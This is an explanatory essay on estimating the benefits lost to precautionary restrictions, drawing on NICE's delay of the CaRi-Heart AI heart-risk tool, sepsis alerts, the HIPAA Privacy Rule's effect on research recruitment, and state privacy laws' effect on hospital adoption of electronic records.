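# Measuring what is lost when useful AI is restricted out of caution

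## What counts as a cost of caution

Governments, hospitals and companies often restrict a technology because they fear it might do harm, before anyone has shown that it does. The restriction may prevent harm, but it may also keep people from benefiting from the technology. Economists count those missed benefits as a cost, called an opportunity cost, just as they count money spent. This cost is hard to measure because it consists of things that did not happen, such as diagnoses nobody made or studies nobody ran. Health care has faced this problem for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises it too, and hospital AI tools provide a concrete example.

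One example is CaRi-Heart, software from the Oxford University spin-out Caristo Diagnostics that looks for inflammation around the heart's arteries in CT scans that patients with chest pain already have. In March 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on what to use, limited the tool to research. On 2 December 2026 NICE recommended it for everyone who has such a scan after chest pain. About 300,000 people in England have one each year, according to NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*. The Oxford team behind the tool estimates from modelling that it could prevent 12 per cent of cardiac deaths among them. *NHS Approves AI That Predicts Heart Attacks a Decade in Advance* (Faisal, 2026) gives the team's absolute figures as 129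 fewer cardiac deaths for every 5,000 patients, or about 7,740 a year across England.

Multiplying the annual figure of 7,740 by the 3.7-year delay gives an estimate of about 29,000 deaths caused by the delay. That number is almost certainly far too high, and most of the difficulty of the subject is working out by how much.

NICE had reasons for caution in 2023. Its guidance, *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease* (2023), cites one study of 3,912 people in which the software predicted cardiac death better than a conventional risk model. But British doctors did not use that model, nobody had data on whether patients fared better after the test, it was unclear what treatment a worrying result should lead to, and the company had not set an NHS price. A decision can be sensible on evidence like this and still turn out to have caused a large loss, so estimating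 the loss is a separate task from judging the decision.

### Kinds of restriction

A precautionary restriction is a rule or decision that delays, limits or blocks a use because someone fears harm that no one has yet shown. The CaRi-Heart decision fits this definition a little loosely, because NICE seems to have worried less that the software would injure people than that the NHS would pay a great deal for scans that changed nothing. Still, money spent on a useless test cannot be spent on a useful one, and the patients who went without the analysis are in the same position whichever fear led to the decision.

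Some restrictions limit how data can be used. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) describes a US health-care organisation that blocked an AI tool for clinical decisions because one of its doctors had put data from over 100 patients' records into the tool. The HIPAA Privacy Rule is a much broader restriction. It has governed the use of identifiable health information across the United States since 2003, and its effect on medical research is the best-studied precedent.

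Other rules require approval before sale. In 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an alert system for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection. MedCity News (2026) reported that the system's developer, Bayesian, had by then spent years working with the agency to settle definitions of sepsis and test the system in different hospitals. Banning a use goes further. According to a June 2025 paper from the Cato Institute, a think tank that argues for light regulation, US legislators have proposed more than 800 AI laws since 2022, and some would outlaw certain types of AI.

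Staged release makes a technology available gradually. In October 2026, NICE backed temporary NHS use of five AI tools that help find prostate cancer on MRI scans while researchers gather more evidence on their value (pharmaphorum, *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*). NICE had rejected the same arrangement for CaRi-Heart, partly because so many patients would have qualified that it could have been expensive. How much better staged release is than delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that learning from real-world use generally favours faster adoption, because regulators learn little by waiting.

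Finally, a company can build the restriction into its product, for instance by training a chatbot to decline questions about drug doses. This doesn't require a regulator. A user who is refused may then ask a pharmacist, search the web or give up, and the size of the loss depends on which they do.

### What belongs in the count

The Cato paper divides the opportunity cost of AI regulation by time. In the short run, it is the cost of administering the rules plus the output people forfeit because of them; in the long run, it is the products that never appear. The long-run part is a useful reminder, but the short-run part combines two different things. Compliance cost is the staff time, money and paperwork needed to obey a rule. A foregone benefit is the good a restricted use would have done, minus the harm, compared with what people used instead. A reporting duty can be expensive to obey without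 changing who uses the technology, while a ban costs almost nothing to obey but its foregone benefits may be enormous. Compliance costs also appear in company accounts, so a study that counts what is easy to count will tend to measure them and miss foregone benefits.

Transfers between organisations should not be counted either. Caristo charges private patients £495 a scan. If caution stopped the NHS from buying 1,000 scans at that price, Caristo would lose £495,000 of revenue and the NHS would keep the same amount. Society's loss would be the value of the health benefits from the scans minus the value of the resources needed to provide them. Similarly, if a rule moves customers from one firm to a rival with an equally good product, the first firm's lost revenue is a transfer to the rival.

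Then there are the costs a company takes on by choice. Many AI sepsis tools have run in hospitals without FDA review, as general decision-support software, and Bayesian's founder, Suchi Saria, argues that any AI tool affecting patient care should face the scrutiny hers did. Work that Bayesian would have done anyway is no cost of the FDA's rules. Hospitals hold back voluntarily too: Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, collects examples from technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere. Patients may lose just as much from a hospital's own reluctance as from a statute, but repealing the statute would not help them. (The line blurs when a hospital holds back because it fears a lawsuit.)

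### Two errors, and what the precautionary principle says about them

A decision about an unproven technology can wrongly restrict something that would have done net good or wrongly permit something that does net harm. Which of these is called a type I error depends on the starting hypothesis. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) calls wrongful restriction a type I error because its analysis starts from the hypothesis that the innovation is harmless. Drug trials usually start from the hypothesis that the drug does not work, so approving a useless drug is the type I error. Two authors can therefore both recommend keeping type I errors rare but want opposite policies.

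Sepsis alerts offer a plausible example of each error. Hospitals around the world adopted a sepsis model from the software company Epic. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that when outside researchers tested a widely used proprietary model on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Those figures match the account of Epic's model in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), which adds that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of its alerts in 2023. TREWS, the system behind Bayesian's product, did better. Among 6,877 sepsis patients in five hospitals, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower where a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). Nobody randomised how fast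 clinicians responded, so some of that gap may reflect better-staffed wards or easier cases. Even so, a rule barring all sepsis alerts would have spared staff a poor tool but probably led to more deaths by excluding a good one.

The precautionary principle is the best-known guide to choosing between the errors, though it has more than twenty definitions. Kaivanto arranges three of them by strictness. Under the weak form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" where damage may be serious or irreversible. The strong form, from the 1998 Wingspread Statement signed by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and does not mention cost. A super-strong version from 2002 sets a higher standard of proof than any criminal court,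 requiring the activity to stop "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

Critics of precaution tend to criticize the super-strong version, and they do not always check that the person or policy they are criticizing supports it. For example, the Cato paper describes Colorado's AI law as embracing the precautionary principle by prohibiting innovations that nobody has shown to be safe. The paper's next sentence describes a much milder duty on developers and deployers to identify and reduce possible harms beforehand.

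The weak form already requires counting foregone benefits, because it requires measures to be cost-effective, and the good a measure prevents is one of its costs. Kaivanto takes "cost-effective" to mean that benefits exceed costs. Even if it meant only the least costly way to reach a given level of protection, foregone benefits would still count when comparing measures. The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, is a celebrated success, but it had such costs too. Some substitutes were many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration and its health benefits in poorer countries.

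Kaivanto also shows where the foregone benefits enter the decision. A regulator looks at the available evidence and asks how much likelier it would be if the technology were harmful than if it were harmless. To keep expected costs lowest, the regulator should restrict when that ratio exceeds a threshold:

threshold = (probability harmless ÷ probability harmful) × (extra cost of wrongful restriction ÷ extra cost of wrongful permission)

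Suppose a tool has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, and wrongly permitting it would cause nine times the loss of wrongly restricting it. The odds against harm are 9 to 1, so the threshold for restricting it is 9 × 1/9, or 1, and any evidence that leans towards harm justifies restriction. If the two errors would cause equal losses, the threshold rises to 9. If the regulator never estimates the foregone benefits, in effect treating them as zero, the threshold falls to zero and the calculation favours restriction whatever the evidence. Estimating these benefits matters most where the science is weakest, because when tests cannot distinguish harmful tools from harmless ones, the decision depends only on the prior odds and the two losses.

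The "innovation principle", which European industry has promoted since 2013, also ranges from weak to strong, as the precautionary principle does. Under its weak form, legislators would fully assess effects on innovation, which is the same accounting as under the weak precautionary principle but starts from innovation rather than risk. Its strongest form mirrors the super-strong precautionary principle and would permit by default anything that critics cannot show to be seriously harmful.

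### The accounting formula

An estimate of foregone benefits, however elaborate, comes down to one sum:

foregone benefit = Σₜ (Uₜ − Rₜ) × b × v ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ

Here Uₜ is how much people would have used the technology in year t without the rule, and Rₜ is how much they used it with the rule. The net benefit per use is b, the value of one unit of that benefit is v, and the yearly discount rate is d. Σ means adding up the years.

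Use with the rule is the easy term to measure, because someone can usually observe it, and it is rarely zero. During the restriction, more than 1,600 people took part in the NHS pilot of CaRi-Heart described in the BBC's *'Game changer' AI detects hidden heart attack risk*, and private patients could buy the analysis throughout.

Use without the rule is counterfactual, so nobody can observe it. The 300,000 scans a year are an upper limit. Analysing all of them at the private price would have cost about £150 million a year, and the NHS is very unlikely to have bought that many analyses immediately. Evidence about what use would have been can come from places without the rule or from how similar products spread.

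The CaRi-Heart figure looks weakest on net benefit per use. The Oxford model implies one cardiac death averted for every 39 patients, or 129 for every 5,000. If those 129 are 12 per cent of the total, about 1,075 of the 5,000 patients would otherwise die of cardiac causes. That is more than one in five, which makes sense only over a long period. The 7,740 deaths averted are therefore best read as the benefit of scanning one year's patients, spread over many later years. The pilot is encouraging, since doctors started a statin or raised the dose for around half the participants, but a prescription does not guarantee a longer life. Doctors can also prescribe statins without the software, and NICE's committee pointed out in 2023 that CaRi-Heart would have less effect on treatment if guidelines came to recommend statins more widely.

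Randomised trials that follow patients to an outcome would give the best estimate of this term, but few exist. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts went beyond diagnostic accuracy to measure results in practice. One compared a hospital before and after installation, which cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes. Another was the TREWS study. The third was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68 per cent of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60 per cent under standard care.

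The value per unit converts deaths averted or hours saved into money for comparison with other costs. For deaths, economists commonly use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in risk, expressed per death averted. For services, they use consumer surplus, which is what a service is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Discounting gives later benefits less weight. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 74 per cent as much as the same benefit today.

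The formula can give a figure far below 29,000 deaths. If the NHS would have analysed 30,000 scans in the first year, with the annual number rising by 30,000 each year after that, the total by December 2026 would be about 268,000, compared with over a million from the simple multiplication. If the true benefit per scan is also half the modelled one, the estimate falls to about 3,500 deaths, roughly an eighth of the original. Both assumptions look reasonable, but neither rests on data, so the estimate depends heavily on guesses. Some of these patients can still start treatment now, so part of the benefit is delayed rather than lost.

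The formula works badly for some harms. Ordinary side effects go into b, but a small chance of catastrophe cannot be usefully averaged over uses. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that near-existential risks make standard cost-benefit analysis hard to apply to AI rules. They favour leaning towards caution while keeping rules open to revision, which gives waiting a value of its own.

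### Finding the missing numbers

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without a rule, but they can estimate it from a natural experiment, in which the rule applies to some people or places and not to similar ones. Suppose one region restricts a hospital tool and its neighbour does not, and deaths per 1,000 patients fall from 50 to 48 in the restricted region and from 50 to 44 in the other. Deaths fell by four fewer per 1,000 in the restricted region, so the estimated cost of the rule is four additional deaths per 1,000 patients. The estimate holds only if deaths would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the rule. Researchers can estimate the difference in use, Uₜ − Rₜ, in the same way by comparing how many hospitals in each region adopted the tool.

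Benefit per use needs more care to estimate, because hospitals that adopt a new tool tend to be richer or better run than those that do not, and their patients might do well without it. Researchers can get around this with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the use of a technology but affects the outcome in no other way. For example, a lottery might give some hospitals a subsidy for the tool. If winning raises adoption by 20 percentage points and lowers deaths by 1 per 1,000 patients across all the winners, then the tool must save about 5 lives per 1,000 patients at the hospitals that adopted it because of the subsidy (1 ÷ 0.20). If the winners also spent some of the money on extra nurses, this estimate would wrongly include the nurses' effect on deaths.

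## Slowed research: the evidence from the HIPAA Privacy Rule

Most US hospitals and health plans had to comply with the HIPAA Privacy Rule from 14 April 2003, when many medical studies were partway through recruiting patients. Some research teams could compare recruitment before and after that date, and others later ran randomised trials of the rule's paperwork. The Institute of Medicine's *Beyond the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2009) reviewed the early results and concluded that the rule, as institutions were applying it, "impedes research without protecting privacy as well as it should". There is good evidence that the rule made individual studies slower and smaller, but almost none on how much medical knowledge the country lost as a result.

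### What the rule requires of researchers

The rule applies to health-care providers, health plans and the clearing houses that process their transactions. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists several ways for researchers to get identifiable information from these organizations. The first is authorization, in which each patient signs a form allowing the use of their information. Federal rules already required informed consent for most research on people, so authorization is a second permission, although one document can contain both.

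The second option is a waiver from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that checks the ethics of research at a hospital or university. The IRB can excuse a study from collecting authorizations if it finds that the privacy risk is minimal, that the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and that it would be impracticable without the identifiable information. A study of thousands of old medical records might qualify, because tracing every patient for a signature would take years.

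Researchers can also use less detailed data. A limited data set omits names and other direct identifiers, and a hospital can share it once the researcher signs an agreement on how to use it. Deidentified data need no permission, but the standard method of producing them removes 18 kinds of identifier, including most dates. *Effect of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*, the evidence chapter of the National Academies' 2009 review, describes how Clause and colleagues converted a limited data set on about 4,700 hospital discharges into deidentified form and lost 31 per cent of the distinct data elements. The losses included the time between episodes of care, which anyone studying readmissions would need.

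A study can lose time at each stage of this process. The hospital has to settle its own policy, the IRB may send the protocol back several times, and every additional hospital may require a separate review. Patients then have to read and sign a longer form. The extra staff time is a compliance cost. Benefits are forgone when fewer patients take part, when those who do differ from those who don't, or when the researchers abandon the study.

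### What researchers reported

The Institute of Medicine's committee commissioned the largest survey, *Influence of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research* (Ness 2007). Thirteen epidemiology societies circulated a web questionnaire, and 1,527 eligible researchers answered. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how much harder the rule had made research, 68 per cent chose 4 or 5. Only about 11 per cent said the rule had strengthened public trust.

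Nobody can calculate a response rate for this survey. The societies emailed 10,347 addresses, but many epidemiologists belong to more than one society, and only those who had applied to an IRB since the rule began were eligible. People whose studies had gone smoothly had less reason to reply, so 68 per cent is probably too high an estimate for the whole profession. Still, more than 1,000 epidemiologists reported serious difficulty, so the problem was probably not limited to a few unlucky cases.

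The HMO Research Network, a group of 15 research centres attached to health-care systems, ran a smaller survey that asked investigators for hours as well as opinions. It got replies from 89 of the 235 it approached. The median investigator reported 20 extra staff hours to comply with the rule, but 12 per cent reported 100 hours or more, and one described a project that needed 1,000 to 2,000 extra hours and $100,000 to $200,000 in unplanned spending. A few badly affected projects account for so much of the burden that multiplying the median by the number of studies in the country would miss much of it.

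Opinions also depended on the respondent's job. In the same network, only 11 IRB administrators replied, and 90 per cent of them said the rule had strengthened patient privacy, compared with 59 per cent of the investigators. But 63 per cent of the administrators also said the rule had made research more difficult, and they had less reason than the investigators to exaggerate.

### Recruitment before and after

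*Potential impact of the HIPAA privacy rule on data collection* (Armstrong, Kline-Rogers and colleagues, 2005) compared two groups of heart patients in a University of Michigan registry who were due for an interview six months after leaving hospital. Before the rule, staff telephoned patients and asked for consent during the call, and 96.4 per cent of 1,221 patients agreed. After the rule, staff posted a consent form and could telephone only the patients who signed and returned it. Consent fell to 34.0 per cent of 967 patients. If the old rate had continued, the registry would have followed up about 600 more people.

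Few of those 600 objected to taking part. Pierson reports in *Potential Adverse Impact of HIPAA on Clinical Research* that 490 patients never answered the letter, staff failed to send 112 of the forms, and only 14 patients returned the form with a refusal. The fall from 96 to 34 per cent therefore mostly reflects people who ignored a letter but would have said yes on the telephone. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that they had read the rule conservatively. They also reported first-year compliance costs of only $8,704.50, a figure that does not account for the missing patients.

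A study of US veterans shows how far a team can adapt to the rule. Wolf and Bennett, whose results appear in the National Academies review, were recruiting for a trial of ways to inform veterans about a cancer-prevention study. Before the rule, research assistants approached patients directly and signed up seven a week at $49 each. Afterward, the assistants had to leave recruitment to hospital staff, and the rate fell to 1.9 a week while the cost rose to $169 each. The team then had desk staff introduce the study and put an assistant in a prominent spot in the clinic. Recruitment recovered to 7.1 a week at $52 each, though it later slipped to 5.2. An evaluation in the first months would have made the lasting loss look several times larger than it was.

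Other changes at the same hospitals may explain part of these before-and-after differences. They can't plausibly explain a fall from 96 to 34 per cent, but they make the smaller changes hard to interpret.

### Randomised trials of the form

*The HIPAA authorization form and effects on survey response rates* (Beebe, Talley and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised experiment, which removes that problem. The researchers posted a health survey to 6,939 residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota, and included a one-page authorization form for a random half of them. The response rate was 39.8 per cent with the form and 55.0 per cent without it.

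In *The Impact of HIPAA Authorization on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research*, Dunlop, Graham and colleagues (2007) asked 384 African American outpatients whether they would join a study of a blood-pressure drug. With an ordinary consent form, 39 per cent said yes, compared with 27 per cent when the researchers added the HIPAA authorization. Patients who saw the authorization were more likely to give privacy as a reason for declining, so it seems to have made them more worried about privacy. The drug study was hypothetical, however, and the patients might have chosen differently in a real one.

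The newest and most realistic trial is by Walling, Wenger and colleagues (2024), in *Standard HIPAA Authorization Forms Decreased Response Rates for a Multi-site Pragmatic Trial*. They were recruiting seriously ill patients from 50 clinics in three University of California health systems. A panel of patients and carers had helped them rewrite the consent form to a ten-year-old's reading level, but the university would not let them change its three-page HIPAA form, which required a school leaver's. The panel feared that some of the HIPAA form's sentences, including a warning that privacy laws might not protect information after its release, would frighten people. The researchers included the form with the invitations to a random third of the 4,632 patients. Within three months, 10.2 per cent of those patients had enrolled, compared with 14.8 per cent of the others.

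| Study | Outcome | Before the rule or without the form | After the rule or with the form | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Consent to follow-up, before and after the rule | 96.4% | 34.0% | 65% |
| Wolf and Bennett | Veterans recruited per week, before and just after the rule | 7.0 | 1.9 | 73% |
| Beebe and colleagues | Survey response, randomised | 55.0% | 39.8% | 28% |
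| Dunlop and colleagues | Willingness to join a hypothetical study, randomised | 39% | 27% | 31% |
| Walling and colleagues | Enrolment within three months, randomised | 14.8% | 10.2% | 31% |

The three trials involved very different patients and forms, but in each the authorization form reduced participation by a little under a third. The declines in the before-and-after comparisons are more than twice as large, probably because the trials isolate the effect of the form, whereas the comparisons reflect everything the institutions changed in response to the rule, such as who could approach a patient and whether staff could telephone.

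Even the trials don't quite show what would happen without the rule. Walling and colleagues still needed a signed authorization to read a patient's medical record. In the group that was sent the authorization form, 136 of 1,543 patients (8.8 per cent) returned it. In the other group, only nine of 3,089 had completed one by three months, during telephone follow-up. Leaving the form out brought in more participants for the questionnaire, but the team later had to make many more telephone calls to get permission to read their records.

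Researchers can often make up for a loss of this size. If participation falls by 31 per cent, a team needs to invite about 45 per cent more people to enrol the same number (1 ÷ 0.69). In a large health system this adds to spending on postage and staff, so the loss becomes a compliance cost. In a study of a rare disease there may be nobody left to invite. The team must then accept a smaller sample with margins of error about a fifth wider (1 ÷ √0.69), which is enough for the study to miss some real effects of a treatment.

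### Who drops out

A smaller sample is less of a problem if the people in it resemble those who are missing. Otherwise the study has selection bias, which inviting more people does not fix. In a Canadian stroke registry, Tu and colleagues (also covered by the National Academies) found that 7 per cent of the patients who consented to join had died in hospital, against 22 per cent of those who had not joined. The sickest patients could not give consent, and staff were reluctant to approach their families. Data from the enrolled patients alone would have made stroke look far less deadly than it was. The registry then switched to using deidentified data without consent, which removed the bias but made follow-up interviews impossible.

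Evidence that HIPAA forms cause such bias is mixed. In Michigan, the patients who returned the form were older, more often married and less likely to die within six months. The Minnesota trial found little sign of bias in who replied, perhaps because its form was only one page long. But people who had received the form reported better health and less smoking. *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) authorization and survey nonresponse bias* (Beebe, Ziegenfuss and colleagues, 2011) checked these answers against medical records. Of the respondents who had received the form, 27.3 per cent had at least two other illnesses, compared with 24.6 per cent of everyone the team had written to, so they were slightly sicker than average even though they described themselves as healthier. The form may have made some people less willing to admit to poor health, an effect that counting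 participants would not reveal.

Critics of consent rules often cite a 1996 Minnesota law that required patients' authorization before outside researchers could use their records. *Medical records and privacy* (McCarthy, Shatin and colleagues, 1999) describes a study, done for the FDA, of whether a pain medicine caused seizures. The researchers wrote to 140 members of a Minnesota health plan and telephoned those who did not reply, and 26 of the 140 (19 per cent) signed an authorization. In five health plans in states without such a requirement, the researchers obtained records for 93 per cent of 132 patients.

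The two percentages measure different things. In Minnesota the patients decided, whereas in the other states doctors and hospitals did, and nobody asked the patients about this particular study. *The impact of requiring patient authorization for use of data* (1998), a second study under the same law, reports a very different result. When staff at the Olmsted Medical Center asked 15,997 patients during a visit for general permission to use their records in research, 90.6 per cent agreed and only 3.6 per cent refused. Refusals were more common among patients who had come about their mental health, so research on mental illness could still be biased.

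Woodward and Hammerschmidt (2003), in *Requiring Consent Vs. Waiving Consent for Medical Records Research*, argue that the law never required more than this general permission and that its critics had misread it. If they are right, the 19 per cent figure shows what happens when researchers send patients a letter about one specific study, and most of the loss was avoidable under the law as written. A legislature that wanted to protect both consent and research could largely do so by having clinics ask every patient for general permission once, in person.

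### The rule and its over-cautious interpretation

The clearest evidence that HIPAA also slowed research comes from a study of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, that Ness was running at the University of Pittsburgh. Before the rule, the study recruited 12.4 women a week. In 2002 recruitment stopped for four months while the hospital decided how to comply. From April 2003 the hospital allowed no waivers, and the study recruited 2.5 women a week. In October the hospital began to allow waivers if each woman's doctor agreed first, and the rate rose to 5.7. In June 2004 the hospital merged with another organisation and withdrew the waiver, and the rate fell to 3.3.

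The federal rule stayed the same from April 2003 to June 2004, so it cannot explain the changes in recruitment during that period. Changes in hospital policy alone roughly doubled recruitment and then nearly halved it. Even the most permissive policy left recruitment at less than half its old level, but part of that remaining gap may also have been due to hospital policy, because the rule did not clearly require the doctor's agreement either.

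Other institutions were stricter than the rule required. The rule allows hospitals to rely on a waiver approved by a single board, but when researchers at the University of Washington asked 19 hospitals to accept their university's approval, all 19 insisted on their own review. Seventeen hospitals in the San Francisco Bay area restricted a state cancer registry's access to patient data, although state law required them to report cancer cases and the rule allowed them to. The dispute lasted two years and nearly ended a study of why African Americans in the area had higher rates of lung cancer.

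Newgard and colleagues asked 27 hospitals in Los Angeles County to join a study of records from children injured in car crashes, which involved no contact with the children. Six hospitals refused, and the rest took a median of 118 days to approve it. Before the Privacy Rule, all 27 had approved a trial of emergency breathing treatment for children that went ahead without prior consent and carried far greater physical risks. The researchers could not prove that HIPAA caused the difference, and the hospitals may have been more willing to join a trial that might save lives in their own emergency rooms.

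Some researchers abandoned their studies. O'Herrin and colleagues looked at proposals for medical-record research at the University of Wisconsin. In early 2003, as the university came into full compliance, 16 per cent of proposals needed review by the full committee, up from 7 per cent over the previous two years. Researchers dropped 77 per cent of the proposals that went to the full committee, or about one in eight of all those submitted. O'Herrin and colleagues did not establish why, and some of the proposals may have been weak. In the survey of epidemiologists, according to MDedge, 11 per cent had thought of a study but never submitted it because they expected their IRB to refuse, so those studies would not appear in any IRB's records.

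Fear of punishment explains much of this caution. Nine of the 19 hospitals in the Washington study cited the rule's civil and criminal penalties as their main reason for insisting on a full review. In a survey of health-services researchers by the professional society AcademyHealth, 26 per cent said concern about penalties had impeded access to data. A hospital that shares data improperly may face a fine and bad publicity, while one that refuses a researcher faces almost no consequences. But HHS's policy was to seek compliance before imposing penalties. The National Academies recommended clearer guidance and some protection from lawsuits for IRB members who act in good faith.

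Whether to count over-caution as a harm of the rule depends on the decision at hand. It belongs in an assessment of what HHS caused by issuing a complicated rule with heavy penalties, since hospitals were always likely to respond this way. But anyone deciding whether to repeal the rule should consider clearer guidance first, because it might recover much of the lost research and leave patients' protections intact. Some of the burden did come from the rule's text. SACHRP, an HHS advisory committee, pointed in *Administrative burden of IRB waiver of the authorization requirement* to research that was exempt from ordinary ethics review because its data were anonymous but that still needed a HIPAA waiver, and called the extra step unnecessary.

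### From single studies to a national total

Before the rule took effect, HHS's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* forecast that the whole rule would cost $17.6 billion over ten years, including $585 million for the research requirements. In 2002 HHS simplified the waiver criteria and cut the research figure by $146 million, to about $439 million. *HIPAA Privacy*, in the trade newsletter Health Information Compliance Alert, describes the original $585 million as the cost of the waiver provisions. The forecast covered compliance costs and did not include the value of research lost because patients did not enroll or studies were not run.

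In 2009 the National Academies reported that no one had measured or even estimated the aggregate cost to research since April 2003. A 2006 review article asserted that the real costs had exceeded the forecast but gave no figures.

The studies described above can't simply be scaled up to estimate the total loss. A total would require the number of affected studies in the country, the share of each study's information that researchers failed to recover by other means, and the value of that information to patients. The trials help start this calculation by showing how many participants a form deters, but they don't measure the value of the missing knowledge.

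That value varies enormously from study to study. Suppose a million people take a pain medicine that causes one extra seizure a year for every 10,000 users. If doctors would have stopped prescribing it as soon as they learned of the problem, each year of delay in discovering it would mean about 100 avoidable seizures. The same delay does little harm if the medicine is safe, or if researchers can answer the question elsewhere, as McCarthy and colleagues partly could with records from other states. Most of the delays probably did patients very little harm, and a few may have done a great deal, but no one can tell which from a count of abandoned proposals.

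### What the rule did for privacy

A full estimate would also have to subtract the value of the privacy patients gained. HHS called these benefits significant but hard to quantify, and did not estimate their total monetary value. It argued that patients who distrust the system may avoid treatment, particularly for mental illness or HIV, or may hide facts their doctors need. It also pointed out that a company can profit from using medical information while the patient bears the harm if the information gets out, which gives companies a reason to use it too freely.

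The revised research figure of $439 million comes to about 15 cents a year for each of the 290 million people then living in the United States. If Americans valued the added privacy in research at more than that on average, the expected paperwork was worth its cost. This comparison is little help in judging whether the rule as a whole was worthwhile, because it leaves out the missing studies, which might have been worth far more than the paperwork.

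The limited evidence suggests that the rule improved privacy modestly. The Institute of Medicine concluded that it had reduced public concern about medical privacy without eliminating it, and that some provisions placed a heavy burden on research while adding little protection. In a survey of heart specialists, 44 per cent said the rule had increased confidentiality, but only 9 per cent said it had reduced breaches of privacy. Such respondents are poorly placed to know, because prevented breaches, like studies that never happened, are hard to observe. Nobody compared the rate of breaches in research before and after 2003, so the rule's benefits are about as uncertain as its effect on research.

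### Health research under European rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, allows health research on several legal grounds besides consent, but Ireland added its own regulations that generally require explicit consent. *What GDPR and the Health Research Regulations (HRRs) mean for Ireland*, a legal analysis, compares this requirement with HIPAA authorization and considers the Irish version more burdensome. It finds that the American complaints about recruitment, paperwork and abandoned studies closely match the experience of Irish researchers. This is evidence of a similar pattern but doesn't show its size, and it has the same weakness as the American surveys, because the people reporting the losses are the ones who bear them. The Irish losses also shouldn't be attributed to the GDPR alone, since other member states chose looser rules.

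The EU has since moved away from study-by-study consent. Its European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, will let researchers apply to public bodies for access to health data, while patients will be able to opt out. The main provisions on research are due to apply from 2029, so there are no results yet. The closest comparison may be Olmsted County, where clinics still ask patients once for general permission. About 95 per cent agree, according to *A Novel Socioeconomic Measure Using Individual Housing Data in Cardiovascular Outcome Research*, and the linked records have supported more than 2,000 publications. But the county has been a centre of medical research for decades, and patients in countries with less trust in their institutions may opt out more often.

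## Slower spread of a technology: privacy law, electronic records and infant deaths

Researchers studying HIPAA have counted missing participants and abandoned studies, but nobody has traced either to a patient's death. Amalia Miller of the University of Virginia and Catherine Tucker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer by studying state laws that limit what hospitals may disclose, often more strictly than HIPAA does. In one paper they estimated how much these laws discouraged hospitals from buying electronic medical records (EMRs), software for storing and exchanging patient information. In another they estimated how many newborns EMRs save.

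Together, the two papers suggest that state privacy laws caused hundreds of infant deaths a year while EMRs were spreading. The first step of the argument is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The second step is weaker, because if the headline estimate were correct, newborn deaths should have fallen faster after 2007 than they did.

### Why a privacy law might slow sales of software

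An EMR is useful to a hospital even if no other hospital has one. Nurses spend less time on paperwork, and doctors can see what colleagues on another ward have prescribed. It becomes more useful as nearby hospitals adopt EMRs too, because they can then send the history of a patient who arrives unconscious or is seeing a new specialist. Each hospital that adopts an EMR therefore makes adoption more attractive to the others, which economists call a network effect. A privacy law that makes records harder to exchange reduces this benefit, so it can lower sales of the software without restricting the software itself. But a privacy law could also increase sales, if patients who feel protected object less to electronic records.

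By 2002 about half the states had privacy laws covering hospitals. Georgia's law limited who could see test results, according to slides by Miller and Tucker, while Massachusetts restricted information on psychiatric care, drug and alcohol use, and HIV status. New Hampshire required written consent for almost any release. Its penalty was only $50 per violation per day, or the damages if greater, but hospital IT staff told the two economists that hospitals feared bad publicity far more.

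Miller and Tucker (2009), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, found that state privacy laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by more than 24 per cent. INFORMS's *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%* (2009), a summary from the journal's publisher, puts the effect at 11 per cent in each three-year period. In states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption made its neighbours about 7 per cent more likely to adopt, but there was no such effect in states with a law.

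Hospitals' choices of brand also suggest a network effect. In a 2008 draft of the study, Miller and Tucker separated suppliers that had committed to common data standards from those that had not. Hospitals tended to buy a compatible system when their neighbours had one, but a privacy law weakened this tendency by 32 per cent. The reduction was 67 per cent for Meditech, a supplier whose systems communicated mainly with one another. If hospitals in privacy-minded states were simply slower to buy computers, they would have no obvious reason to care less about matching their neighbours' software.

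### Comparing states that chose their own laws

A simple comparison in the 2008 draft gives the opposite result. Hospitals in states with privacy laws were slightly more likely to have an EMR by 2005, even after adjustment for characteristics such as size and age. But these states were also richer and more populous, and their legislators may have passed the laws partly because electronic records were already spreading.

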